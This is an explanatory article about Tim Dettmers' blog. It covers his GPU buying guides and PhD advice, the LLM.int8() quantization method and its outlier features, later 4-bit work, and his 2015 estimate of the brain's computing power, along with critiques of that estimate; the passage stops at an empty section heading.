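# Tim Dettmers' blog: GPU guides, quantization and the case against AGI

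## The blog, its author and its guides to GPUs and PhD applications

Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist who works on running large neural networks on cheap hardware. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, according to *Frontier Local AI* (2026), Cohere Labs' notice for an online talk that September. Dettmers writes that he worked on software for industrial automation while studying for a first degree in applied mathematics at The Open University. By his account, he then took a master's degree in Lugano and a PhD at the University of Washington, which he finished in 2024 with the thesis *Accessible Foundation Models*. He specialises in quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. He maintains bitsandbytes,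 a free software library for quantization, which is growing by 2.2 million installations a month according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page. He is also one of two lead authors on QLoRA, a 2023 method for fine-tuning a quantized model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters takes 840 GB of memory by the ordinary method and 46 GB with QLoRA, according to the conference slides *QLoRA* by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues.

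Dettmers' blog has the motto "Making deep learning accessible" (deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers) and contains a small number of long posts. In September 2026, the category list beside his *dlab Open Source Week* (2026) counted eight posts on hardware, seven on deep learning, and four each on academic life and science. He published his first guide to buying graphics processors in August 2014 and an essay on the computing power of the brain in 2015. In late 2018 he added the guide to PhD applications and a guide to the other parts of a deep learning computer. In 2022 he wrote about choosing a graduate school and about running language models in 8-bit arithmetic. The last edition of the graphics processor guide dates from January 2023. He published "Why AGI Will Not Happen" on 10 December 2025 and two posts on coding agents in January 2026.

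### Why moving data costs more than computing

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were designed for computer games, but they also suit neural networks because neural networks mainly do matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a table of inputs by a table of learned weights and adds up the products. Makers advertise a GPU by its floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of these calculations it could do each second if it never had to wait for data.

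In *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, the blog's longest-running post, Dettmers ranks that figure last. He ranks Tensor Cores first. These are the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply small matrices in very few clock cycles, and he considers them so important that he recommends no GPU without them. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its computing units per second, is second. Caches, small stores of fast memory close to those units, are third.

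The ranking follows from how long each operation takes. On NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, released in 2020, fetching a value from the card's main memory takes about 380 clock cycles. Fetching it from the L2 cache, which the whole chip shares, takes about 200 cycles, and fetching it from the shared memory inside each processor block takes about 34. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes 4 cycles, and a Tensor Core does a 4×4 matrix multiplication in 1. One fetch from main memory therefore takes about as long as 95 multiply-and-add steps done one after another.

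Dettmers works through an example that multiplies two 32×32 matrices on eight processor blocks, about a tenth of an RTX 3090 gaming card. Both matrices are first loaded together from main memory into shared memory, which takes 200 cycles. Without Tensor Cores, each block then reads from shared memory eight times and does eight rounds of multiply-and-add. With them, a single read fills 64 Tensor Cores, which do the multiplication in one cycle. Cards from the RTX 30 series onwards can also copy data asynchronously, fetching the next piece from main memory while the chip works on the last one, which hides 35 of the 200 cycles.

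| Clock cycles | No Tensor Cores | Tensor Cores | Tensor Cores, asynchronous copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load from main memory | 200 | 200 | 165 |
| Read from shared memory | 8 × 34 = 272 | 34 | 34 |
| Multiply and add | 8 × 4 = 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 504 | 235 | 200 |

Waiting for main memory takes up 40% of the time without Tensor Cores and 85% with them.

Dettmers calls the example simplified, and it contains two slips. He uses 200 cycles for main memory, which is his figure for the L2 cache. With his main-memory figure of 380, the first two totals would be 684 and 415 cycles, and Tensor Cores would save 39% of the time instead of 53%. He also counts 64 small multiplications where the full product takes 512, because each of the 64 blocks of the result is a sum of eight products. The correct count would raise the arithmetic from one cycle to eight. Neither slip weakens the conclusion,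 since slower main memory only makes the wait for data a larger share of the total.

A more serious gap is that the example measures latency, the delay before data arrives, while bandwidth is the volume that arrives per second. Dettmers moves from one to the other rather quickly. His better evidence for bandwidth comes from real workloads. Even when training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Tensor Cores reach only 45% to 65% of their rated speed. Bandwidth also predicts speed fairly well across two generations of data-centre cards. The A100 moves 1,555 GB per second and the older V100 moves 900, so the A100 should be 1.73 times as fast. Dettmers tested this by correcting NVIDIA's own benchmarks for the larger batches and better networking that had inflated the newer card's results. He got 1.70 for a translation model built as a transformer, the network design behind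 today's language models, and 1.43 and 1.47 for two image networks. The bandwidth estimate is therefore close for the transformer but about a fifth too high for the image networks.

Cache size matters for the same reason. RTX 40 cards have 72 MB of L2 cache, compared with 6 MB in the RTX 30 series. During training, the matrices of BERT Large, a 2018 Google language model, fit entirely in the larger cache, so the chip fetches them from main memory only once. Dettmers estimates that this makes multiplying them 1.5 to 2 times as fast, with smaller gains for larger models.

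### From specifications to a purchase

Dettmers advises buyers to consider memory first, because a model that does not fit on a card will not run without extra programming, however fast the card is. In 2023 he recommended at least 12 GB for image generation and at least 24 GB for work with transformers. He suggested that readers unsure of their needs rent a cloud GPU for a while and measure them. When a reader asked him to choose between an RTX 3060 with 12 GB and a faster RTX 3070 with 8 GB, he picked the 3060 for anyone who just wanted things to run.

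Among the cards with enough memory, the buyer takes the one with the most speed per dollar. On that measure the RTX 4070 Ti led for inference (running a trained model) and the RTX 3080 for training in 16-bit arithmetic. Dettmers did not recommend either without reservation, since both fall short on memory for many uses. His actual recommendations sit in a flow chart, which Mill (2023), in *Which GPUs to get for deep learning*, summed up as an RTX 3090 or 4090 for transformer research. For a small university or company cluster Dettmers would have bought 66% to 80% workstation cards of the type he calls the A6000 Ada and filled the rest with H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre flagship of the time. (A reader, Andrea de Luca, pointed out in the comments that the card's name is RTX 6000 Ada and that Dettmers had also put the older A6000 in the wrong generation.)

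These charts are estimates. Dettmers had no access to H100 or RTX 40 cards when he wrote the 2023 edition, and he left out 8-bit training because he did not know how fast their caches were. He also warned that NVIDIA had quietly weakened its gaming cards before, giving the RTX 20 and RTX 30 series slower Tensor Cores than the professional cards built on the same designs. Consistent with Dettmers' account, Hart (2026) reported in *Gamers' Secret 5 Nvidia GPUs Power Cheap Local LLMs* that a community-made software module released that October raises 16-bit Tensor Core throughput on an RTX 3090 Ti by up to 80%.

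Heat and electricity are the next limits. A GPU slows down above 80°C, and cards packed side by side easily get that hot. A better computer case lowers the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees, while a gap between the cards lowers it by 10 to 30, so Dettmers recommends spreading them out on extension cables, as he and other PhD students in Washington had done for four years. Four RTX 3090s draw 1,400 watts, which leaves only 200 for everything else on a common 1,600-watt power supply. He suggests capping each card's power in software. When he tested this on four RTX 2080 Ti cards running BERT Large, the most demanding workload he knew, lowering the cap by 50 watts reduced speed by 7%.

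He advises just as firmly against paying for faster motherboard slots, which improve performance by perhaps 1% to 7% in a four-GPU machine, or for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast cable between cards, which adds almost nothing below about 128 GPUs. In the companion guide to the other components, Dettmers (2018) drew on seven workstations he had built and ordered the advice by how much money people usually waste on each mistake.

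Dettmers compares the cost of buying a desktop with that of renting a GPU in the cloud. A desktop with one RTX 3090 costs $2,200, while a V100 of similar speed costs $2.14 an hour on Amazon's cloud service. If the owner uses the desktop 15% of the time, it consumes 591 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $71 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting for the same hours costs $2,311 after 300 days, so the desktop is cheaper from about then on. His rule of thumb is therefore to buy if you expect to do deep learning for more than a year.

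The result depends on the 15% figure, and Dettmers writes that most personal machines run only 5% to 10% of the time and that people nearly always overestimate their use. With those figures, his formula gives a later break-even point, between 440 and 880 days, so the rule is too favourable to buying for many individuals. Dettmers instead concludes from the low figures that research groups should share a cluster, where he puts typical use above 35% for PhD students and above 60% for a company. Rental prices have also changed. Hart gives a median of $3.06 an hour for an H100 on the rental market Vast.ai in October 2026, about 43% more than the V100 price in the calculation, for a card two generations newer.

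### The editions from 2014 to 2023

The first edition went online on 14 August 2014, when most readers only needed to know whether to buy a GPU at all. In *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, Dettmers (2014) told them to expect speedups of 20 times over an ordinary processor, and 50 times on larger problems. Another early version of the post gives these figures as 10 and 20 times (Dettmers, 2014).

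The version history at the foot of the post shows how quickly such advice goes out of date. In March 2015 Dettmers recommended the GTX 970 and the GTX 580, but he dropped the GTX 580 a month later and thanks a reader for pointing out its software problems. He added a section on Amazon's cloud GPUs in August 2015, then shortened it in June 2016 because they were no longer efficient. The April 2017 edition added speed per dollar. In that edition he was still unenthusiastic about using several GPUs together, because he had found that large dense networks gained almost nothing from it and that the extra cards were mainly useful for running separate experiments at the same time.

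In August 2018 he reworked the performance analysis for the RTX 20 series, the first gaming cards with Tensor Cores. That November he put measured data into the charts and added a warning about overheating. The edition of 7 September 2020 covered the Ampere cards. A new feature let their Tensor Cores run twice as fast on matrices in which two of every four weights are zero, by skipping those zeros. Dettmers had researched such sparse networks, and critics had told him that GPUs could not exploit them. The Ampere cards could, though he still called the feature experimental in 2023. The RTX 3090's large coolers and power draw made four-card machines hard to build, and two weeks later he added the advice on power caps.

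The January 2023 edition added the RTX 40 series and the H100, the flow chart, and the discussion of the L2 cache and hardware for asynchronous copying. Its final revision, which Dettmers dated 30 January 2023, added a chart with five years of electricity costs. He had published no newer edition by September 2026. Some of the text was already old in 2023. His answer on whether AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, would catch up refers to a data-centre card "planned for 2020". Its forecast that NVIDIA would keep its lead for at least a couple more years seems to date from the same time.

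### What the last edition predicted, and what has overtaken it

Dettmers expected GPUs to run out of easy improvements. Smaller transistors no longer made on-chip memory faster, stacked high-bandwidth memory cost too much for consumer cards, and makers could not keep raising power consumption for long. He saw three remaining sources of progress: chiplets (small chips joined so closely that they act as one), specialised circuits, and number formats with fewer bits. He thought AMD was ahead on chiplets and saw no public plans for them at NVIDIA. He forecast widespread 8-bit training and inference within months, widespread 4-bit inference within a year, and the first competitive language model trained in 4-bit within one to two years. He considered 2-bit training "pretty impossible", though still easier than shrinking transistors further.

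Dettmers predicted that combined progress in algorithms and hardware would last until about 2032, and that later gains would come from networking and using more chips. He concluded that a card with 8-bit support would be a solid investment for nine years, because going down to 4 or 2 bits would probably add little. In his December 2025 essay, however, he wrote that real improvement in GPUs had ended around 2018.

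That last piece of advice is now the most outdated. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, announced in March 2024, has Tensor Cores for 4-bit numbers, and its data-centre version joins two large chips into one GPU, the design Dettmers had seen no plans for. His own recent work also goes against the advice, at least for running models. In September 2026 he reported good output from a 35-billion-parameter model at 1.5 bits per weight, running at 450 tokens (word pieces) per second on Apple hardware. In the same post he promises a 125-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB card. At 1.5 bits per weight, the weights alone would fill 23.4 GB, so the model could conceivably fit but would leave little room for anything else. A machine with 128 GB, such as a large MacBook or NVIDIA's DGX Spark, is meant to hold a 550-billion-parameter model. Computers like these, whose processor and GPU share one large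 pool of memory, are not in the 2023 recommendations but are now worth considering for anyone who wants to run big models at home.

The memory thresholds have lasted better than the list of cards. Popular AI (2026), in *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?*, recommends 16 GB for everyday use of language models at home, 24 GB for quantized models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, 32 GB for long documents and 64 GB or more for models of about 70 billion. So 24 GB is still enough for a useful machine. Dettmers' insistence that no single specification is enough to judge a GPU has held up too. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that ample memory could not make up for slow software in tests of a 27-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's newer RTX 5090.

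In 2023 he also wondered whether consumer GPUs would still matter by the 2030s, since a company might sell access to a good model for less than the cost of the electricity a home card uses. For now, he is working on the assumption that they will still matter. The Cohere Labs notice for his September 2026 talk gives rising AI costs as a reason to run models on one's own hardware.

### The guides for PhD applicants

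Dettmers wrote "Machine Learning PhD Applications: Everything You Need to Know" in November 2018, after five universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had admitted him. Dettmers (2018) argues that admissions committees look for research potential and judge it by publications and letters from professors they know. He says they use test scores only as a filter, and three of the top five American departments admitted him with a quantitative score at the 86th percentile. He advises weaker candidates to spend a year on research internships before applying, as he did.

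Dettmers estimates that an applicant to one top school has a 38% chance of admission with a degree from a top-two undergraduate university, one to three publications, a strong letter and personal connections. He gives a 5% chance to an applicant from an ordinary university outside the top 20 with more than four publications and two strong letters. Only the schools and publication counts come from hard data, and he inferred the rest from talking to admitted students. His estimates are 14% for applicants from top-four universities and 21% for those from top-20 universities with slightly more publications, which suggests small samples. He also thought the AI boom was unlikely to last, and valued the degree partly as insurance. In *PhD Application Advice for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Joshi (2021) nevertheless recommended the guide as the place to start.

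In "How to Choose Your Grad School", from March 2022, Dettmers ranks the advisor first and fellow students a close second. He gives less weight to an exact match of topics, because about two thirds of his friends had changed direction by their second year. Students keep the research style they absorb from the people around them. In arguing for prestige, he wrongly says that a PhD from a top school raises the chance of becoming a professor from 0.06% to 2.8%. The 2.8% is his estimate of the share of all professors who come from each such school, and a graduate's chance also depends on how many graduates the school has.

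## LLM.int8() and the outlier features that disrupt 8-bit models

In August 2022 Dettmers offered a way to halve a model's size and so get around the memory limit that his buying guide puts first. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes and tests the method. Dettmers also wrote a blog post about the method and the outlier values that had made earlier methods fail. He had tried both topics on people at a conference and concluded that quantization, like a printer, interests nobody as long as it works. The post, which he calls the more speculative version of the paper, therefore spends more time on the outliers.

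### Number formats and rounding

A model's size in memory is its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes. Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) describes the usual formats. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 for the digits, so it cannot hold numbers much above 65,000. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 for the digits, which gives it the range of FP32 with less precision. Int8 has no exponent and can represent only 256 evenly spaced whole numbers. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, takes 352 GB in BF16. Running it took eight 80 GB data-centre cards at about $15,000 each.

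The commonest way to turn a list of numbers into Int8 is absolute-maximum quantization. If m is the largest absolute value in the list, each number x becomes

q = round(127 × x / m)

and multiplying q by m / 127 recovers x approximately. The fraction m / 127 is also the gap between neighbouring values that the format can represent, so a single large entry widens the gap for every other number in the list. The table works this through for six values from Dettmers' post, first alone and then with an outlier of −67 added.

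| Original | Int8, no outlier | Recovered | Int8, with outlier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −6 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −14 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −23 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 0.34 | 20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.53 |
| −2.11 | −127 | −2.11 | −4 | −2.11 |
| −67.00 | | | −127 | −67.00 |

The outlier widens the gap from 0.017 to 0.53. Three of the six values become zero, and the average error across all six rises from about 0.003 to 0.12. Dettmers writes that after a few layers of this, only noise is left.

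### The algorithm

A transformer layer multiplies a table of activations, with one row per token and one column per feature, by a table of weights. LLM.int8() first gives each row of activations and each column of weights its own scaling constant m, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own row. Each entry of the result comes from one row and one column, so the program can undo the scaling afterwards using the product of their two constants.

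In large models that is not enough, because the outliers fill whole columns, so almost every row contains one. Dettmers gives a typical column with the values −60, −45, −51, −35, −20, −67 from token to token. A separate constant for each column of activations would isolate the outliers, but the multiplication sums across those columns, so no single factor could undo the scaling afterward.

The second part of the method takes the columns out:

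1. Find every column of activations with at least one value of magnitude 6 or more.
2. Multiply those columns by the matching rows of weights in 16-bit arithmetic.
3. Quantize everything else to Int8 with the row and column constants, multiply it, and scale the result back.
4. Add the two results in 16-bit.

Dettmers and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 6 stopped the loss of quality. Models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most seven such columns, so more than 99.9% of the values are still multiplied in 8-bit.

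### Accuracy, memory and speed

The main test measured the perplexity of five language models, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on a sample of web pages. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Perplexity | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, no quantization | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Int8, one constant per table | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
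| Int8, row and column constants | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With a single scaling constant, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. LLM.int8() keeps perplexity within 0.2 of the original model's at every size. It also matched 16-bit accuracy on four standard tests of reasoning and language for Meta's OPT models up to 175 billion parameters, while the ordinary 8-bit method fell to chance.

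The perplexities fit the paper's explanation less neatly than its text suggests. Performance collapses at 13 billion parameters, and the loss at 6.7 billion with row and column constants (0.83) is slightly smaller than at 1.3 billion (0.91). The smallest model also does very badly with a single constant, and it too has outliers, with a median of −23.

LLM.int8() cuts BLOOM's memory use by a factor of 1.96 and lets OPT-175B fit on a server with eight RTX 3090 gaming cards, but it does not make most models faster. Splitting and converting the numbers takes time, and 8-bit multiplication saves enough time to offset this only when the matrices are large enough to keep the whole GPU busy. For one layer of a model the size of GPT-3, LLM.int8() ran 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but for a layer of a 6.7-billion-parameter model it ran at 0.86 times the speed. Hugging Face tested whole models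 and found BLOOM 15% to 23% slower. T5-3B, a small Google model, went from 45 milliseconds per token on two cards to 312 on one, and a day's work on the code brought that down to 173. There was little reason to use LLM.int8() for small models that already fit on one card.

### The claim of a phase shift at 6.7 billion parameters

The paper counts a column as an outlier feature if it reaches magnitude 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. Dettmers and colleagues looked for such features in ten models. In a model with 6 billion parameters, the most common outlier appeared in 62% of layers and at 28% of positions, with a median of −17. In one with 6.7 billion, the most common outlier appeared in every layer and at 75% of positions, with a median of −40. The larger of these two models produces about 150,000 outlier values for a text of 2,048 tokens, all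 in the same six columns.

To test whether these columns matter, the researchers set them to zero. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, and the average share of attention on the most-attended token fell from about 40% to 20%. Zeroing seven random columns instead raised perplexity by 0.1%. So the trained models depend on a few columns out of thousands.

In the post, Dettmers also guesses what the columns are for. He thinks a transformer has two streams of processing, one that builds features to describe the input and one that deletes features irrelevant in context. A column that is always large makes deletion easy, because a layer can multiply it by a weight of the right sign and push an unwanted feature so low that the next non-linear function turns it into zero. This works best if all layers use the same column, and he believes they start to do so at around 6.7 billion parameters. Attention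 then becomes very sparse, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, become dense. Below that size, researchers can delete about 30% of a language model's feed-forward weights without serious harm, but above it they can delete well under 5%. He concludes that there are two types of transformer and that results from one should not be generalised to the other. He asks readers to be sceptical of the findings that are not in the paper.

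The evidence for the threshold is thin. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the 6.7-billion one is Meta's, so they differ in training data and software as well as in size. The next smaller model in Meta's series has 2.7 billion parameters, and it has outliers in fewer layers (52%) than the 1.3-billion one (64%). The paper also reports that outliers spread smoothly, with no sudden jump, when the models are ordered by perplexity instead of size. Dettmers lists this among his main findings, but it fits poorly with his division of transformers into two types.

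### What later training experiments found

Other people had trained the ten models, so comparing them could not separate the effect of size from the effects of training. For *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues trained their own models, keeping the architecture fixed at 6 billion parameters and changing one setting at a time. Simple 8-bit quantization reduced performance by 0.09% in models trained with strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and by 1.36% in those trained with weak weight decay. Training in FP16 left models far more sensitive to quantization than training in BF16, and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) also increased sensitivity.

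Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. With plain 8-bit rounding and no special treatment of outliers, it lost at most 0.26% on average over eight tasks. OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, loses about 42% on three similar tasks. They also tried to predict which models would quantize badly by counting outlier features as the 2022 paper does. Dettmers helped them reproduce the count, but they found no clear correlation.

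Changing the architecture can also reduce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a redesigned transformer block that kept outliers small at 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold, and learned as well as the standard block. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention head's output by a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the largest activation in each layer fell from 1,053 to 94 on average. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

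However, those extreme activations mostly occur on a few tokens, such as the first, while Dettmers' outliers occur on nearly all tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat the two separately in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They found outliers of Dettmers' kind in all four recent open-weight models they examined: two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. One of the four, Qwen3-Next, already has gated attention. Its largest activation is only 38.5, but one column still stands out across tokens.

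Their explanation starts from normalization, in which a transformer divides all of a token's features by their overall size. One huge value raises the divisor and so shrinks all the others. The learned weight on the huge feature is tiny (0.006 in one case, against an average of about 1), so that feature adds little to the result. When they capped activations at 100 in a 2-billion-parameter model, training broke down. Adding an explicit gate after normalization shrank the outliers and slightly improved performance.

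This is fairly close to what Dettmers had guessed in 2022, since in both accounts the large columns act on other features and carry little information themselves. His claim that trained transformers commonly rely on such columns has held up well, as has the practical lesson that a quantization method has to deal with them, but the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold has not held up. When Jonathan Kummerfeld, a reader of the post, asked whether a change to the architecture could serve the same function as the outliers, Dettmers replied that it seemed possible.

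### From 8 bits to 4, and whether anything is left to gain

In the same month, Hugging Face used bitsandbytes to add LLM.int8() to its software library, which most people use to run open-weight models. The library replaces a model's ordinary layers with 8-bit ones as it loads the model, so users do not need to retrain anything. That December, *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) compared models that take up the same amount of memory at different precisions, such as a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, with weights at 3 to 8 bits and activations left at 16. For a fixed amount of memory, 4 bits was almost always best. Only a better number format and splitting the weights into small blocks, each with its own scaling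 constant, improved the trade-off further.

QLoRA (2023) applied quantization to fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes (96 bits) per parameter: 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. QLoRA freezes the weights at 4 bits and trains only small added matrices, so only those matrices need gradients and averages. This reduces the total to a little over 5 bits per parameter.

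Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, writes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips implement all the findings of the 4-bit study in hardware. Their NVFP4 format does use the same elements, with 4-bit floating-point numbers in small blocks that each have their own scale. Dettmers had left quantization for coding agents in August 2024, partly because he saw diminishing returns. In a late-2024 interview, Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*, he described quantization as "kind of solved". He considered 4 bits good for running models but "quite questionable" for training them, because models trained on more data per parameter need more bits. The Decoder reported that he called a study of this effect the most important paper in a long time, although the study's largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

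Dettmers was too pessimistic about low-precision training. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter, with most of the arithmetic in 4 bits. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run, and the gap widened only slightly towards the end. The speedup can be useful but much smaller than the step from 16 bits to 4 might suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes training on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, roughly 20% faster than in BF16, before switching to BF16 for the final stretch. The stored weights stayed in 16 bits throughout.

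Outliers are still the main obstacle. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) attributes the fragility of 4-bit training to them and traces many of them to an average offset that all tokens share, which its method separates out before rounding. *OffQ* (2026) still describes running a model with weights, activations and stored context all at 4 bits as challenging, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) was still comparing recipes for 4-bit training. "Solved" was therefore premature, though "diminishing returns" fairly describes the speed gains. Dettmers has since returned to the subject with his models at 1.5 bits per weight, which aim to fit a larger model into the memory people already have.

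## The 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power and the forecast of a singularity after 2080

In July 2015, seven years before LLM.int8(), Dettmers based an argument about the future of AI on the resources needed to move data. His essay "The Brain vs Deep Learning" responds to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and AI to reach human intelligence by 2030. Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms the world.

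Dettmers argues against this timetable. He says a single neuron works much like a small convolutional network, so a whole brain needs at least 10^21 FLOP/s. He also says the practical speed of supercomputers grows slowly because memory, networks and electricity limit it. He concludes that machines with the brain's computing power are unlikely before about 2080.

### From a single neuron to 10^21 FLOP/s

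A convolutional network finds patterns in an image by sliding small tables of weights, called filters, across it. Dettmers sees the same operations inside a neuron. The strengths of its synapses, the contact points where signals arrive from other neurons, act like the weights in an ordinary network layer. The dendrites, branching fibres that lead to the cell body, combine these signals over space and time as a filter does. A strong input can set off a dendritic spike, a local discharge that amplifies signals in neighbouring branches. Dettmers compares this to max-pooling, in which a network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The cell body then converts the result into a firing rate, and a random process sometimes stops the cell from firing, much like dropout.

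Kurzweil had multiplied neurons, synapses and firing rate. Dettmers adds the work of the dendrites:

8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10^21

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6×10^10 | Neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | Firings per second of an average neuron |
| 10,000 × 5 | Synapses per neuron, over five time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | Branches per dendrite, dendrites per neuron, and again five time steps |

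Each firing takes 62.5 million operations, so one neuron requires 12.5 billion FLOP/s. The five time steps are based on the psychological finding that people take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. Dettmers calls the total a lower bound because it leaves out, among other things, learning, gene regulation, protein signalling and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

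Several of these numbers disagree with others in the essay. Dettmers gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, or 116 per neuron, and 300 billion dendrites, or 3.5 per neuron. With those totals, the same formula yields about 9×10^17, some 1,200 times less. His synapse total is probably too low, since other estimates reach 2,000 or 3,000 per neuron. The time factors do not match either, because a video frame lasts 33 milliseconds while the formula repeats the whole calculation every 5 milliseconds.

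His figures for particular cell types come closer to his overall estimate. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 100 million Purkinje cells, each with some 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. Dettmers gives them filters of 10 × 1,000 × 5, and the same multiplication yields 5×10^20 FLOP/s. Purkinje cells therefore account for nearly half the total, though they are only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons. The 50 billion granule cells, which make up most of the cerebellum, contribute only 4.5×10^16. Dettmers writes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing and that the cerebrum does almost everything important with the results. An early critic found this absurd because the cortex has far more synapses.

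### Why critics think the figure is too high

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. Multiplying them implies a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on one branch and is far from most of the others. A simulation could process the synapses first and then pass a summary of each branch towards the cell body. The two counts would then add up to about 10,250 operations instead of multiplying to 2.5 million.

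Byrnes also rejected the two factors of five for time. A program can store the neuron's current state and update it at each step instead of going back over every combination of past moments. Finally, most synapses at any moment have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds, which cuts the computation by roughly another factor of ten. He put the combined reduction at a factor of about 50,000, which would leave 2×10^16 FLOP/s, though he warned readers not to treat this as his own estimate of what a brain needs. In December 2025 he added a note disowning many details in the opening part of his critique, but said he was more confident than ever in the part about the calculation.

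The objection seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and would to anyone who follows the convolution analogy through.

A convolutional network applies its filter at every position, so counting its operations requires multiplying the number of positions by the size of the filter. A neuron's filter doesn't move, because each synapse stays where it is. A reader named Rick made a related point in a comment on the essay, that a neuron resembles one filter in one place and not a whole layer. Dettmers agreed that this was the best interpretation and would change his estimate, but thought his overall point still stood.

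The early critic of the cerebellum claim also disputed the firing rate, writing that neurons fire less than once per second on average, not 200 times. If so, a formula that counts computation for each firing gives a result at least 200 times too high. Dettmers could keep 200 as the number of updates per second in a simulation, which Byrnes was willing to accept, but he presents it in the essay as a firing rate. The reduction from a lower firing rate also overlaps with the one Byrnes gets from inactive synapses, so the two cannot simply be combined.

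Another reader, Anton, questioned the whole method, arguing that the computing needed to model a neuron need not equal the computing that the neuron does. Simulating the physics of one transistor, for example, takes a great deal of computing, yet a transistor only switches on and off. Dettmers called this "quite right", and added that researchers can remove 90% of a neural network's parameters without loss. He still thought a rich model was reasonable, because a learning system may have to do a lot of useless processing to find what is useful.

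Dettmers' figure is also close to a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. A reader, Dirk Bruere, calculated that the brain's 20 watts therefore allow at most about 10^22 operations per second. If 10^21 were a lower bound, the brain would be working within a factor of ten of that maximum, even before counting the processes that Dettmers says would add many orders of magnitude. Landauer's limit applies to erased bits and not directly to FLOP/s, so the calculation casts doubt on his estimate but doesn't refute it.

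*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's September 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough survey of such estimates. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for human-level performance, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He lists Dettmers' figure with two others of the same size, one based on protein interactions and one on microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give cells their shape.

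Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers. His report also cites an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where the consensus for a faithful copy of a brain lay between 10^18 and 10^25. So 10^21 is an ordinary figure for simulating a brain in detail, but there is little support for the essay's use of it as the minimum for matching what a brain can do.

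### Whether better algorithms could manage with less

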